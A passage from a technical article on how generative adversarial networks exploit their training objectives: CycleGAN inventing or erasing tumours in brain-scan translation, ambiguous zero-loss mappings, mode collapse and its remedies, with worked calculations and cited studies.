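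CycleGAN changed the most diagnoses. The classifier labelled more of its translations as tumorous when its target data contained more tumours. CycleGAN removed tumours from scans when it was trained with only healthy T1 images as targets, and added tumours to scans of healthy brains when the targets were all tumorous.

The classifier's results for the conditional GAN varied less, but the model's pixel error changed with the share of tumours in the training data, and in the example images the tumours appeared gradually and grew as that share rose. The model trained with only a pixel loss was the most consistent. Its only clear failure came when it had to translate a tumour after training on data that contained none. When every training slice contained a tumour, it still translated healthy brains. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the healthy tissue around each tumour, from which the model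 could learn what healthy tissue looks like in T1.

### The price of a faithful translation

A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the adversarial loss rewards a wrong diagnosis. Suppose that half the source scans but all the target scans show tumours, and that the translator is otherwise perfect. If it is faithful, half its outputs show tumours. Writing the shares of tumorous and healthy images as a pair, the outputs have $p = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the target data have $q = (1, 0)$ and the midpoint is $m = (\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

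$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{3/4} + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{1/4}\right) + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{3/4} \approx 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

on a scale that ends at one bit. A translator that paints a tumour into every healthy scan, and paints it realistically, has a divergence of zero. So the faithful translator is not even among the best solutions.

An ideal discriminator assigns a scan with a tumour a 2/3 probability of being real, because such scans are twice as common in the target data as among the generator's outputs. It assigns a healthy scan a probability of 0, because no real target image is healthy. It therefore classifies every correctly translated healthy brain as fake, and the gradient pushes the generator to change it.

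CycleGAN may satisfy the cycle-consistency loss even if every T1 image it produces shows a tumour. To recover the original images, the return translator has to remove only the added tumours and restore what lay underneath. As Cohen and colleagues note, the hidden signal that CycleGAN puts in its translations can carry the information needed to do this.

The plain pixel loss does not reward matching the overall share of tumours. For a given FLAIR scan, it is lowest when each output pixel has the value typical of such a scan, regardless of how many other patients are sick. The conditional GAN is an intermediate case. Its training pairs are correct, so a faithful translator reproduces them and incurs no penalty. Cohen and colleagues suggest that some bias remains because the share of the discriminator's capacity used for tumours may depend on how often they occur.

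The experiment did not test the three losses under the same conditions, though. CycleGAN's source data stayed at 50% tumours while the share in its target data changed, so at ten of the 11 mixtures it could not both stay faithful to the source images and match the target data. The other two models trained on matched pairs, which force the source and target data to have the same share of tumours, so this conflict did not arise. The experiment shows that unpaired training on mismatched collections changes diagnoses. It is weaker evidence of how a conditional discriminator or a pixel loss would perform on mismatched collections, and a pixel loss can't be trained on them at all because it needs pairs.

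The classifier's error rate is another limit. If its mistakes fall equally on both classes, a set of images of which a fraction $t$ really show tumours gets a tumour verdict in a fraction

$$0.8\,t + 0.2\,(1-t) = 0.2 + 0.6\,t$$

Even a healthy set would then be classified as 20% tumorous, and a fully tumorous one as 80%. This makes the absolute figures less accurate but can't by itself produce a trend across models, since the classifier and the test slices were always the same. The classifier could have reacted to artefacts of the translation instead of to tumours, but the pixel error and the example images help to check for this. If anything, the classifier's labels understate the damage. In some of the examples, it correctly reported a tumour for all 33 models, yet the tumour nearly vanished at one end of the range and swelled at the other.

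Cohen and colleagues skewed their data deliberately, and they call their opening demonstration, with all-healthy and all-tumorous targets, a caricature. The penalty for translating faithfully falls quickly as the mismatch between source and target shrinks. With half the source scans tumorous, it is 0.31 bits when all the target scans are tumorous, about 0.07 bits when 80% are and only 0.007 bits when 60% are. Architecture or chance may well outweigh an incentive that small. Even so, matching a 60% target exactly would mean adding tumours to one in five healthy scans, which no clinic could accept. Any other feature whose frequency differs between the two collections creates the same pressure, even if nobody has labelled it.

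Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret such images without proper tools to verify the translation, but they did not object to using the images as extra training data for other networks.

### False highways and false tumours

The same thing happens outside medicine. Richter and colleagues reported in 2021 that translators from video-game frames to street photographs added trees to the sky. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect extensively, studying target images that contain a class of objects missing from the source images, which they call an unmatchable class.

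In one experiment they translated aerial photographs into street maps. They trained and tested the translators only on photographs without highways, but varied the share of maps with highways in the target data from none to roughly 60%. Highways on the maps are all one particular orange, so the researchers could find every false highway by its colour, without a fallible classifier. All the existing translators they tested produced more false highways as the share of maps with highways rose.

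Their own translator, StegoGAN, stores the unmatchable information separately, an idea similar to the extra channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for the hidden signal. In training, the first half of the generator turns a real map into an internal representation. A small additional network scores each part of this representation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for parts judged to have no counterpart in photographs. StegoGAN sets the high-scoring parts aside and makes a photograph from the rest. Before translating the photograph back into a map, it adds faint noise to destroy any hidden signal, then puts back the parts it set aside so that it can still reconstruct the highways.

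When StegoGAN translates a real photograph during training, it gives the generator the parts it set aside from a map. The output can then contain the highways needed to satisfy the discriminator, without the generator having to fabricate any. StegoGAN also produces a clean version without the added parts, and a further loss penalizes differences between the two versions wherever the scores are low. A penalty on the scores stops the network from setting everything aside. After training, StegoGAN produces only the clean version.

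StegoGAN drew no false highways at any mixture. For the medical test, Wu and colleagues adapted Cohen and colleagues' protocol to a newer collection of brain scans. All 800 source scans were healthy, 60% of the 800 target scans showed tumours, and all 335 test scans were healthy, so any tumour in a translation had to be false. By the calculation above, a faithful translator would incur a penalty of about 0.40 bits under these conditions. An existing tumour detector counted the false tumour pixels. The rival methods included GcGAN, which uses geometric transformations to enforce consistency, and SRUNIT, which trains the translator to withstand small disturbances of the input.

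| Translator | False tumour pixels per 10,000 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.9 | 89.8 |
| GcGAN | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| SRUNIT | 15.1 | 58.9 |
| StegoGAN | 1.1 | 58.5 |

StegoGAN and SRUNIT have almost the same FID, but SRUNIT produced nearly 14 times as many false tumour pixels. GcGAN has a far better FID than CycleGAN, yet it produced slightly more false tumour. FID measures the distance to a target collection in which most scans show tumours, so adding false tumours can improve the score. The average pixel error, which compares each output with the same patient's true scan, was lowest for StegoGAN, at 36.3, compared with 42.5 for SRUNIT and 39.9 for CycleGAN.

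The paper's text describes translating T1 scans into FLAIR, but the heading of its results table gives the reverse. The comparison between the methods should hold either way, though the discrepancy makes the figures harder to compare with those of Cohen and colleagues.

The success is also narrow, because the test contained no sick patients. It shows that StegoGAN does not add tumours, but not that it would preserve a real one. In a hospital, some source scans would contain tumours too, so tumours would appear in both collections and differ only in frequency. Cohen and colleagues studied that situation, but StegoGAN was not built for it. The method is also sensitive to the weight of the penalty on the scores. In the highway experiment, a weight of 0.3 worked best. Lowering it to 0.2 raised the FID from 77 to 141, and raising it to 0.6 brought back false highways, at 19 pixels per 10,000.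 Wu and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as unmatchable is subjective, since any two collections differ if you look closely enough.

### A swap that costs nothing

Collecting source and target data with the same proportion of tumour images would remove the reward for changing diagnoses. The translator could still get diagnoses wrong, because incorrect pairings can satisfy both losses, as with the photographs and maps.

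*The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) illustrates this with a translator that turns pictures of handbags into pictures of matching shoes. Suppose it turned every striped bag into a chequered shoe and every chequered bag into a striped shoe. If the two patterns were equally common and the return translator reversed the swap, both losses would be zero even though every shoe had the wrong pattern. Similarly, if exactly half the scans in each collection showed tumours, a translator could in principle add tumours to all the healthy scans and remove them from the rest.

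In general, let $G$ and $F$ be a pair of translators with zero loss, and let $\varphi$ be any reversible rearrangement of the source images that leaves their distribution unchanged. Mathematicians call $\varphi$ an automorphism. Now rearrange the images before translating them, and undo the rearrangement after translating them back:

$$G' = G \circ \varphi, \qquad F' = \varphi^{-1} \circ F$$

The inputs to $G$ have the same distribution as before, so its outputs do too, and the discriminator has nothing new to detect. The round trip still returns every image, because

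$$F'(G'(x)) = \varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$$

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved this and its converse in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*. Any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism, $\varphi = F \circ G'$, so there are exactly as many perfect solutions as automorphisms of the source data.

Moriakov and colleagues also showed that automorphisms are common. Swapping two images of equal probability gives one. Any collection of images with continuous variation, say in lighting or object size, has infinitely many, since two ranges of equal probability can always be swapped. Most of these would be wildly discontinuous, and a neural network might never learn them. But if an invertible generative model can produce the images from normally distributed random numbers, every rotation of those numbers gives a smooth automorphism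 of the images. The researchers consider this assumption realistic for natural images because such models work so well.

The same mathematics applies to the skewed brain scans. Two collections with purely continuous variation are equivalent as probability spaces, even if half the images in one and all the images in the other show tumours. A reversible mapping with zero loss therefore exists between them, but it can't be faithful, because it has to add tumours to the tumour-free images in the first collection.

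Moriakov and colleagues then checked whether training finds such solutions in practice. They trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into itself. The network could have left every digit alone, the obvious solution, but it learned to permute them, for example turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. If a network represents a digit's identity separately from its style, and all ten digits are equally common, each of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ permutations is an automorphism, and only one is right.

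Researchers also tested mirror symmetry in brain scans. Brains are roughly symmetrical, so mirroring every scan should hardly change the distribution of images. They trained CycleGAN to translate between T1 and FLAIR scans, then compared its outputs with mirrored copies. Mirroring changed the CycleGAN loss little, but it did change how closely the outputs matched the true scans pixel by pixel. The network hadn't learned to mirror its outputs, but the loss would have penalised it little for doing so, even though mirroring a scan puts a tumour in the wrong half of the brain.

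One remedy is to penalise the difference between an image and its translation. This helps only to the extent that the two domains look alike. For T1 and FLAIR, even the correct translation changes most pixels, so the penalty must have a small weight, and then it barely separates the correct solution from the others. In the brain scans, a larger weight reduced the symmetry but didn't always bring the translations closer to the true images. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between substantially different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

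Retraining a model gives some idea of how many different translations its objective allows. Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, used CycleGAN to translate MRI scans of a benign nerve-sheath tumour from one kind of image to another. When they retrained it with identical settings, the same tumour looked different each time, often with altered features and weaker contrast than real tumours have. They note that researchers commonly train such a model several times and keep the version that looks best to them, a practice they find unsatisfactory. The differences between runs could also come partly from ordinary training noise.

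Comparing several runs could serve as a rough screen, since the data do not determine a detail that changes from run to run. But it would miss the bias that Cohen and colleagues found, because a skewed target collection pushes every run in the same direction. Sallé and colleagues used the translated scans only to train a network that outlines tumours, and deliberately varied the tumours' brightness so that the network would not depend on any one rendering. Their method ranked first for this tumour in an international competition in 2022.

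### Why training often finds the intended mapping

CycleGAN usually turns horses into zebras in the same pose, even though many wrong solutions would also satisfy its training objective. Galanti and colleagues propose that the intended mapping tends to be the simplest one that matches the target distribution. Exchanging stripes for checks takes additional computation, and a network only just large enough for the task lacks the capacity for it. If this is right, researchers have been choosing networks of the right size without knowing why size mattered.

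Their toy example is to map one line segment onto another parallel to it, with points spread evenly along each. Infinitely many mappings preserve the even spread, but a network with a single layer of two hidden units can represent only two of them: one that keeps the points in order and one that reverses the order. Limiting the network therefore removes nearly all the ambiguity, but it does not rule out the reversed mapping.

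Galanti and colleagues measure a function's complexity by the number of layers a network needs to compute it. From the hypothesis, they predict that a small enough network should find the intended mapping with the adversarial loss alone, without any cycle-consistency loss. They also predict that extra depth should make the results worse, which it usually doesn't when a network learns from matched pairs. They report that their experiments confirm both predictions. To get good images despite the size limit, they propose first training a small network to settle which image corresponds to which, then training a larger one to produce realistic outputs that stay close to the small network's.

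The permuted digits fit this explanation reasonably well. The network in that experiment passed each image through a narrow layer and had no direct connections from input to output, so copying a digit was presumably no simpler for it than exchanging two digits. Moriakov and colleagues also suspect that the architecture, rather than the loss, keeps such swaps from happening more often. But a simple correct mapping does not prevent errors when the loss favours a wrong one. With the skewed brain scans, the translation that leaves tumours alone may well be the simplest, but a network with enough capacity can still lower its loss by adding or removing them.

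### Conditions that leave one solution

More recently, researchers have looked for conditions under which only the intended translation is optimal. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) proposed dividing both collections into groups by an attribute that the translation should preserve, such as the gender of a face. A single translator must then map each source group onto the corresponding target group. If the groups are tumorous and healthy scans, this rules out a translator that turns tumorous scans into healthy ones and healthy scans into tumorous ones.

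The groups have to differ enough to rule out every other rearrangement. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, restate the exact condition, which is that any two separate regions of the image space must have different probabilities in at least one group. A rearrangement that moved images from one region to the other would need the two regions to have equal probability in every group, so the condition rules it out. When the condition holds, as it can with only two groups, any optimal translator agrees with the intended one except on a set of images with probability zero.

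The problem also occurs outside GANs. Shrestha and Fu found that flows trained without a discriminator also turned photographs of faces into cartoons of unrelated people. When they adapted their grouping method to flows, their first version had its own loophole. It let the network learn a separate path between source and target for each group, and the loss measured how well one common flow followed all the paths. Because the paths were adjustable, training could reduce the loss by changing their scale without moving each group to its target. The method worked inconsistently however carefully they tuned it, and they replaced the objective.

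Labelling every image with an attribute takes a lot of work. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that one matched pair can be enough to identify the correct translation if that translation is sparse, meaning roughly that each input value affects only a few output values. Among translators that match the target distribution, choosing the sparsest leaves only those that shuffle the input values or transform them one at a time. Matching the distribution again reduces these to a finite number. Each remaining wrong candidate agrees with the correct translation only on a set of images with probability zero, so one randomly chosen pair almost surely rules it out.

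In their experiments, Shrestha and colleagues needed only one pair for rotating handwritten digits by 90 degrees. The translation error was 0.20, against 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.35 for the 2024 method, which had the label of every digit. Turning outlines into pictures of shoes rotated by 90 degrees took ten pairs, because real images satisfy the assumptions only approximately and training doesn't reach the exact optimum. The perceived difference from the correct picture was 0.32, against 0.65 for CycleGAN and 0.29 for the 2024 method with its labels. The approach might suit translation between kinds of MRI, since the brightness of a point presumably depends mostly on the tissue there, but they did not test this.

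Their theorem assumes that correctly translating the source data would produce the target data. If the two collections have different shares of tumours, the correct translation does not match the target distribution. A method that requires an exact match therefore excludes it, and a matched pair cannot bring it back. Dividing the data by tumour status could in principle deal with both problems, because tumorous scans would be compared only with tumorous scans and their share would no longer matter. But somebody would have to label the scans in both collections, and the division would protect only the conditions they thought to label.

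## Generators that cover only part of the data

A generator that starts from random numbers can produce images that each look real but together lack much of the variety in the training data. This failure is called mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse to one output is rare, but partial collapse is common.

### Eight clusters in a ring

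*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) shows mode collapse on data simple enough to plot. The training data were points on a plane, drawn from eight small Gaussian clusters (clouds of points densest in the middle) arranged in a ring. The generator should have spread its points over all eight clusters, but it put nearly all of them in one, then moved to another, and kept moving around the ring without settling.

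If the discriminator never changed, the generator would do best by turning every random input into the single point with the highest estimate. Each gradient step moves it part of the way there, so Metz and colleagues describe an ordinary update as a partial collapse. As the generator's output gathers in one cluster, the discriminator learns that points there mostly come from the generator and lowers its estimate for them. The other seven clusters now have higher estimates, so the generator moves to one of them and the cycle repeats. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players who keep adjusting to each other never reach a stable strategy.

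Salimans and colleagues explain why the generator's outputs move together. The discriminator evaluates each output separately, so nothing makes the outputs spread out, and its gradient may point in much the same direction for similar outputs. Once the outputs are identical, gradient descent cannot separate them.

To approximate the fully trained discriminator of the theory, Metz and colleagues simulated $K$ of its future updates, a technique they call unrolling. Write $f$ for the shared objective, $\theta_G$ for the generator's weights and $\theta_D^K$ for the discriminator's weights after the simulated updates. The gradient for the generator is then

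$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, even if the discriminator gets several real updates for each generator update. The second term accounts for how the discriminator would change in response to a change in the generator. The discriminator would change a lot if the generator moved every point into one cluster, so this term discourages that move. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters.

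"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" used images that stack three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel. This gives 1,000 equally common combinations, which a digit classifier can count. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 31 combinations without unrolling and 327 with ten unrolling steps. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, the averages were 628 without unrolling and 817 with ten steps.

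Missing variety is hard to notice in photographs. Metz and colleagues trained four models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and searched for the random input that made each model's output closest to a given training image. The model trained with ten simulated updates came closest for 61% of the images, and the ordinary model for less than 1%. Yet the models' samples showed no obvious difference in visual quality. Dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most common kinds of image.

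### What a discriminator of limited size misses

Even if training settles down, the missing variety may not return. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator with $p$ weights cannot reliably tell the full data distribution from a limited set of images. Take $m$ images at random from the real distribution, and imagine a generator that outputs only these, each equally often. Suppose that

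$$m \geq \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, no discriminator of this size can raise the objective more than $\epsilon$ above its value for a perfect generator. Here $c$ is a constant, and $\Delta$ bounds the terms in the objective, so a bounded function must replace the logarithm. $L$ limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its weights, and $L_\phi$ limits how sharply the objective changes with that output.

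The number of images that suffices grows only slightly faster than the number of weights in the discriminator. It doesn't depend on the number of images in the real distribution, which may be infinite.

The proof is a counting argument. For one fixed discriminator, the average output over $m$ random images is close to the average over the whole distribution, and the chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Discriminators with nearly equal weights behave almost identically, so the proof only has to cover about $e^{p \log(L L_\phi p/\epsilon)}$ of them. With enough images, the two averages are close for all of them at once. More training examples don't help the discriminator, because its number of weights limits what it can distinguish.

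An unlimited discriminator would detect the small set easily, but it could also separate real training images from the output of a perfect generator, because two finite samples from the same continuous distribution have no points in common. Arora and colleagues showed that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a continuous Gaussian distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the maximum. Limiting the discriminator's capacity lets a GAN learn from finite data, but it also prevents the discriminator from detecting a lack of variety.

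The theorem gives a number of images that is enough to fool the discriminator, but fewer might also be enough. For a discriminator with a million weights and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the number is $10^6/0.1^2$, or 100 million images, ignoring the constants and the logarithm. A generator with that much variety might satisfy most users, so the practical question is how much variety real generators have.

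### Looking for duplicate faces

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, set out to learn whether real training exploits this "loophole", as they call it. Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of generated images, so they used the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely images, a batch of $M$ contains a duplicate with a probability of about

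$$1 - e^{-M^2/2N}$$

For $N = 100{,}000$ and $M = 400$, the exponent is $-160{,}000/200{,}000 = -0.8$, and the probability is about 55%. A batch of 400 is therefore often enough to expose a generator that can produce only 100,000 different images.

Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They used a program to select the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then inspected those pairs by eye. They tested generators trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, and a batch of 640 did 90% of the time.

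The paper's rule of thumb is to square the batch size, which gives at most 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training data. The formula above gives about 115,000 from the smaller batch and 89,000 from the larger one, so the two agree reasonably well. The closest training photographs differed from the duplicates, which means the generator had not just memorised its data. ALI, a design that also trains a network to turn images back into random inputs, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates, which suggests about a million faces. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) extends the counting argument to designs of this kind, so the objective doesn't guarantee their greater variety.

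The test can mislead if some images are much more likely than others. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time would repeat it in about 61% of batches of 20, however varied the rest of its output was. Arora and Zhang point out that overproducing one image would also be a defect. Their bedroom generator produced the same pattern of noise in 43 of 900 pictures.

A control test on real photographs would have made the results for faces more convincing. CelebA contains photographs of about 11,000 people, so a batch of 400 should include roughly seven pairs of the same person, if everyone appears equally often. Most of these pairs presumably differ in pose and lighting, but the test depends on people judging such differences consistently.

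Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the theorem, and bad luck in training would not explain the pattern.

"Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution? An Empirical Study" tested Stacked GAN on CIFAR-10, where it had the best Inception Score at the time. Duplicates became likely in batches of 500 generated aeroplanes, but in batches of only 50 cars. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of how many different images a generator can produce, so Stacked GAN could produce about 2,500 different cars, while the dataset contains 6,000.

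### Churches without people

Counting distinct images does not show which ones are missing. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to assign every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes to one of 336 object classes. They then compared the average area of each class in the two sets.

The Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) summarises how generated images differ from real ones in the average area of each object class and in how those areas vary together. Lower values are better. For bedrooms, the FSD was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for the later Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. The distance between two samples of real bedrooms was 5.57, so even StyleGAN's result was well above sampling noise. WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real images on these classes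 but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

The segmentation network might simply have failed to recognise badly drawn people. To rule this out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs and tried to make Progressive GAN reproduce them. Existing methods couldn't find a suitable random input for a generator with 15 layers, so they kept only its later layers, $G_f$, and searched for an internal signal $r$ that reproduced the photograph $x$:

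$$r^* = \arg\min_r \ell(G_f(r), x)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two images, and a further penalty keeps $r$ close to signals that the early layers could produce. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce an object, the whole generator cannot either.

The search recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, with a correlation above 99%, but some objects in real photographs disappeared. Large human figures in front of a church were missing from the reconstruction, with not even a blurred shape in their place. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. A failed search does not strictly prove that the generator cannot produce an image, but the near-perfect results on generated images make it less likely that the search was at fault.

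Bau and colleagues leave open why generators omit people yet keep rarer things such as fountains. A made-up example suggests part of the answer. Suppose a fifth of church photographs show people, and a generator produces perfect photographs of churches without people. An ideal discriminator assigns each of these a probability of being real of

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.44$$

which is only slightly below the 0.5 it would assign if nothing were missing. If the generator began adding people, the first attempts would look wrong, and the discriminator would reject them with near certainty. The generator also gets feedback only on images it produces, so as long as it draws no people, no gradient tells it how to draw them better. The more difficult an object is to draw, the longer this barrier lasts, and people are more difficult than fountains.

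### A translator that ignores its noise

A translator trained on matched pairs can also lose variety. Isola, Zhu and colleagues introduced pix2pix, the supervised translator used as a benchmark for street scenes, in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016). Many photographs could match one label map, since a car could be red or blue. In early experiments, the researchers gave the generator random noise along with the label map, so that different noise could produce different photographs. The generator learned to ignore the noise. The researchers replaced the noise with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and kept dropout on after training, but the outputs still varied only slightly.

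Using the noise does little to lower the objective, as *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017) also observes. Besides the adversarial loss, pix2pix has an L1 loss, weighted by 100, on the difference between the output and the correct photograph. For each pixel, this loss is lowest at the median of the plausible values, so random variation cannot reduce it and usually increases it.

The adversarial loss can fail to restore the variety when each label map occurs only once in the training data, with one photograph. Its ideal solution reproduces the full range of photographs for every label map, but such data contain no examples of that range. A generator that ignored the noise and returned the one photograph paired with each label map would match the training pairs perfectly and have zero L1 loss.

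Isola and colleagues also tried a discriminator that received only the photograph, without the label map. With the adversarial loss alone, the generator collapsed to nearly the same output for every input. When a recognition network trained on real street scenes labeled the generated images, its labels matched the original ones on 22% of pixels, compared with 57% when the discriminator also received the label map. Adding the L1 loss raised these figures to 64% and 66%, nearly closing the gap. The L1 loss helps keep the output tied to the input, even though it discourages variety.

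### Gaming or failed optimisation?

It's debatable whether mode collapse counts as specification gaming, because the ideal objective penalizes it. A generator that reproduces one of eight equal, separate clusters perfectly but omits the rest has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.72 bits, out of a maximum of one. One can therefore argue that the objective is sound and that training failed to find its minimum. The ring of clusters supports this argument, because unrolling leaves the ideal solution unchanged and only makes the generator's updates account for the discriminator's response. The cycling generator also doesn't maintain a low loss, since its loss rises each time the discriminator catches up.

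But nobody trains a GAN on the ideal objective. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, and the discriminator is the most important part of a generator's environment. A generator with limited variety can come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum against a real discriminator, so it has minimised the loss it was given. Arora and Zhang note that the objective approaches its optimal value in practice, even though their tests found many duplicates. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) argues that even optimising the true objective over the whole data distribution rather than a finite sample isn't sufficient to learn that distribution.

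The evidence suggests that the circling generator is a failure of optimisation. A generator that settles on convincing churches without people looks more like gaming, especially if a larger discriminator would bring back some of the variety. The generator that ignores its noise is the clearest case of gaming, because using the noise would have increased one term of the loss.

The boundary between optimisation and specification isn't sharp, though. Metz and colleagues found that unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small, and they suspect it effectively increases the discriminator's capacity. If so, even this change to the optimisation works partly by making the specification stricter.

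### Evaluating several images at once

A hundred pictures of churches without people are suspicious, even if no single one is. Salimans and colleagues therefore proposed minibatch discrimination, in which the discriminator still classifies each image individually but also receives information about how similar it is to the others in its batch. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, this reduced collapse enough that mistakes in counting and perspective became the most obvious defects.

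*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) simplified the idea. Its discriminator calculates how much each internal feature varies across the batch and uses the result as one extra, constant feature. This adds no weights to train.

*PacGAN* (2017) instead has the discriminator judge several images at once, which are either all real or all generated. This helps against missing modes. Suppose the data contain four equally common kinds of image. One generator omits the fourth kind and produces each of the others a third of the time. Another produces all four, but with frequencies of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. An ideal discriminator that examines one image at a time can tell whether it is real or generated 62.5% of the time for either generator. If it examines pairs, it is right 72% of the time for the generator with the missing kind and 66% for the other.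 Packing images together therefore penalizes a missing kind more than an uneven mixture that is equally hard to detect from single images.

### The coverage claims of R3GAN

A more recent remedy changes what the discriminator compares. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built R3GAN around a relativistic loss, which an earlier researcher had proposed:

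$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[-\log\left(1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a score that can be any real number and is higher for images the discriminator rates as more realistic. As before, the discriminator's updates raise the formula's value and the generator's updates lower it. In an ordinary GAN, if one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving every output just across that boundary, even if they all end up in the same place. The relativistic loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real image. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind and that the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing modes.

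Even in a landscape without such minima, gradient descent may not reach the best solution, and Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss sometimes fails to converge by itself. So they added two penalties on the steepness of the discriminator's score, one at real images and one at generated images. On the stacked digits, training diverged with only the penalty at real images. With both penalties, the same small network produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an even spread fell from 0.93 to 0.08. Because only the loss changed, this comparison is their best evidence for the relativistic loss.

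Their comparison with other models is less informative. The full R3GAN produced all 1,000 combinations, compared with 992 for PacGAN, 940 for StyleGAN2 and 99 for DCGAN. But Metz and colleagues found that ordinary GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000, which is why they shrank theirs to study collapse. *AdaGAN* (2017) also reports that simple GANs could generate every combination. A perfect count on this benchmark is therefore little evidence of how well a model covers photographs, and a low count may result from the choice of network.

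For photographs, Huang and colleagues report recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached 0.49 and StyleGAN2 0.43. On small ImageNet pictures, R3GAN reached 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models. R3GAN's discriminator also has a finite number of weights, so the counting argument of Arora and colleagues should apply to pairs of images as well.

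Later users sometimes state the result more strongly. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which uses the model to generate embryo images, says the model's design prevents mode collapse. Small datasets are a severe test of that claim, since De Mitri and colleagues list mode collapse among the problems GANs still have when training images are scarce.

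The theory also gives developers reason to check for lost variety when they distil a diffusion model with an adversarial loss. A one-step copy could produce fewer kinds of picture than the original and still have a low adversarial loss, because its discriminator is finite too. A user who requests one picture per prompt would probably not notice. An additional loss that ties each output to the original model's output for the same random input would counteract the drop in variety. Without that loss, developers could check for the problem easily by running a birthday test on both models, using several hundred pictures from each for the same prompt.

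## StyleGAN's droplets and textures that stick to the screen

Generators sometimes learn to get around limits that their designers deliberately built into the architecture. Two well-documented cases come from StyleGAN, a face generator developed at Nvidia, and its successor StyleGAN2. StyleGAN's images contained blobs resembling water droplets, which apparently let the generator get around a normalisation step. In StyleGAN2's images, hair and fur stuck to particular pixels instead of moving with the head or animal, because the generator used information about position that its designers had not meant to provide.

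StyleGAN starts from a learned 4 by 4 grid and repeatedly doubles the resolution, up to 1024 by 1024. Each layer holds up to 512 feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a feature is present at each position. A separate network turns the random input into a latent code $w$, which controls every layer.

### What adaptive instance normalisation erases

The latent code acts on each layer through adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, invented it to repaint a photograph in the style of a given painting. If $x$ is a feature map of the photograph and $y$ is the corresponding map of the painting, then

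$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

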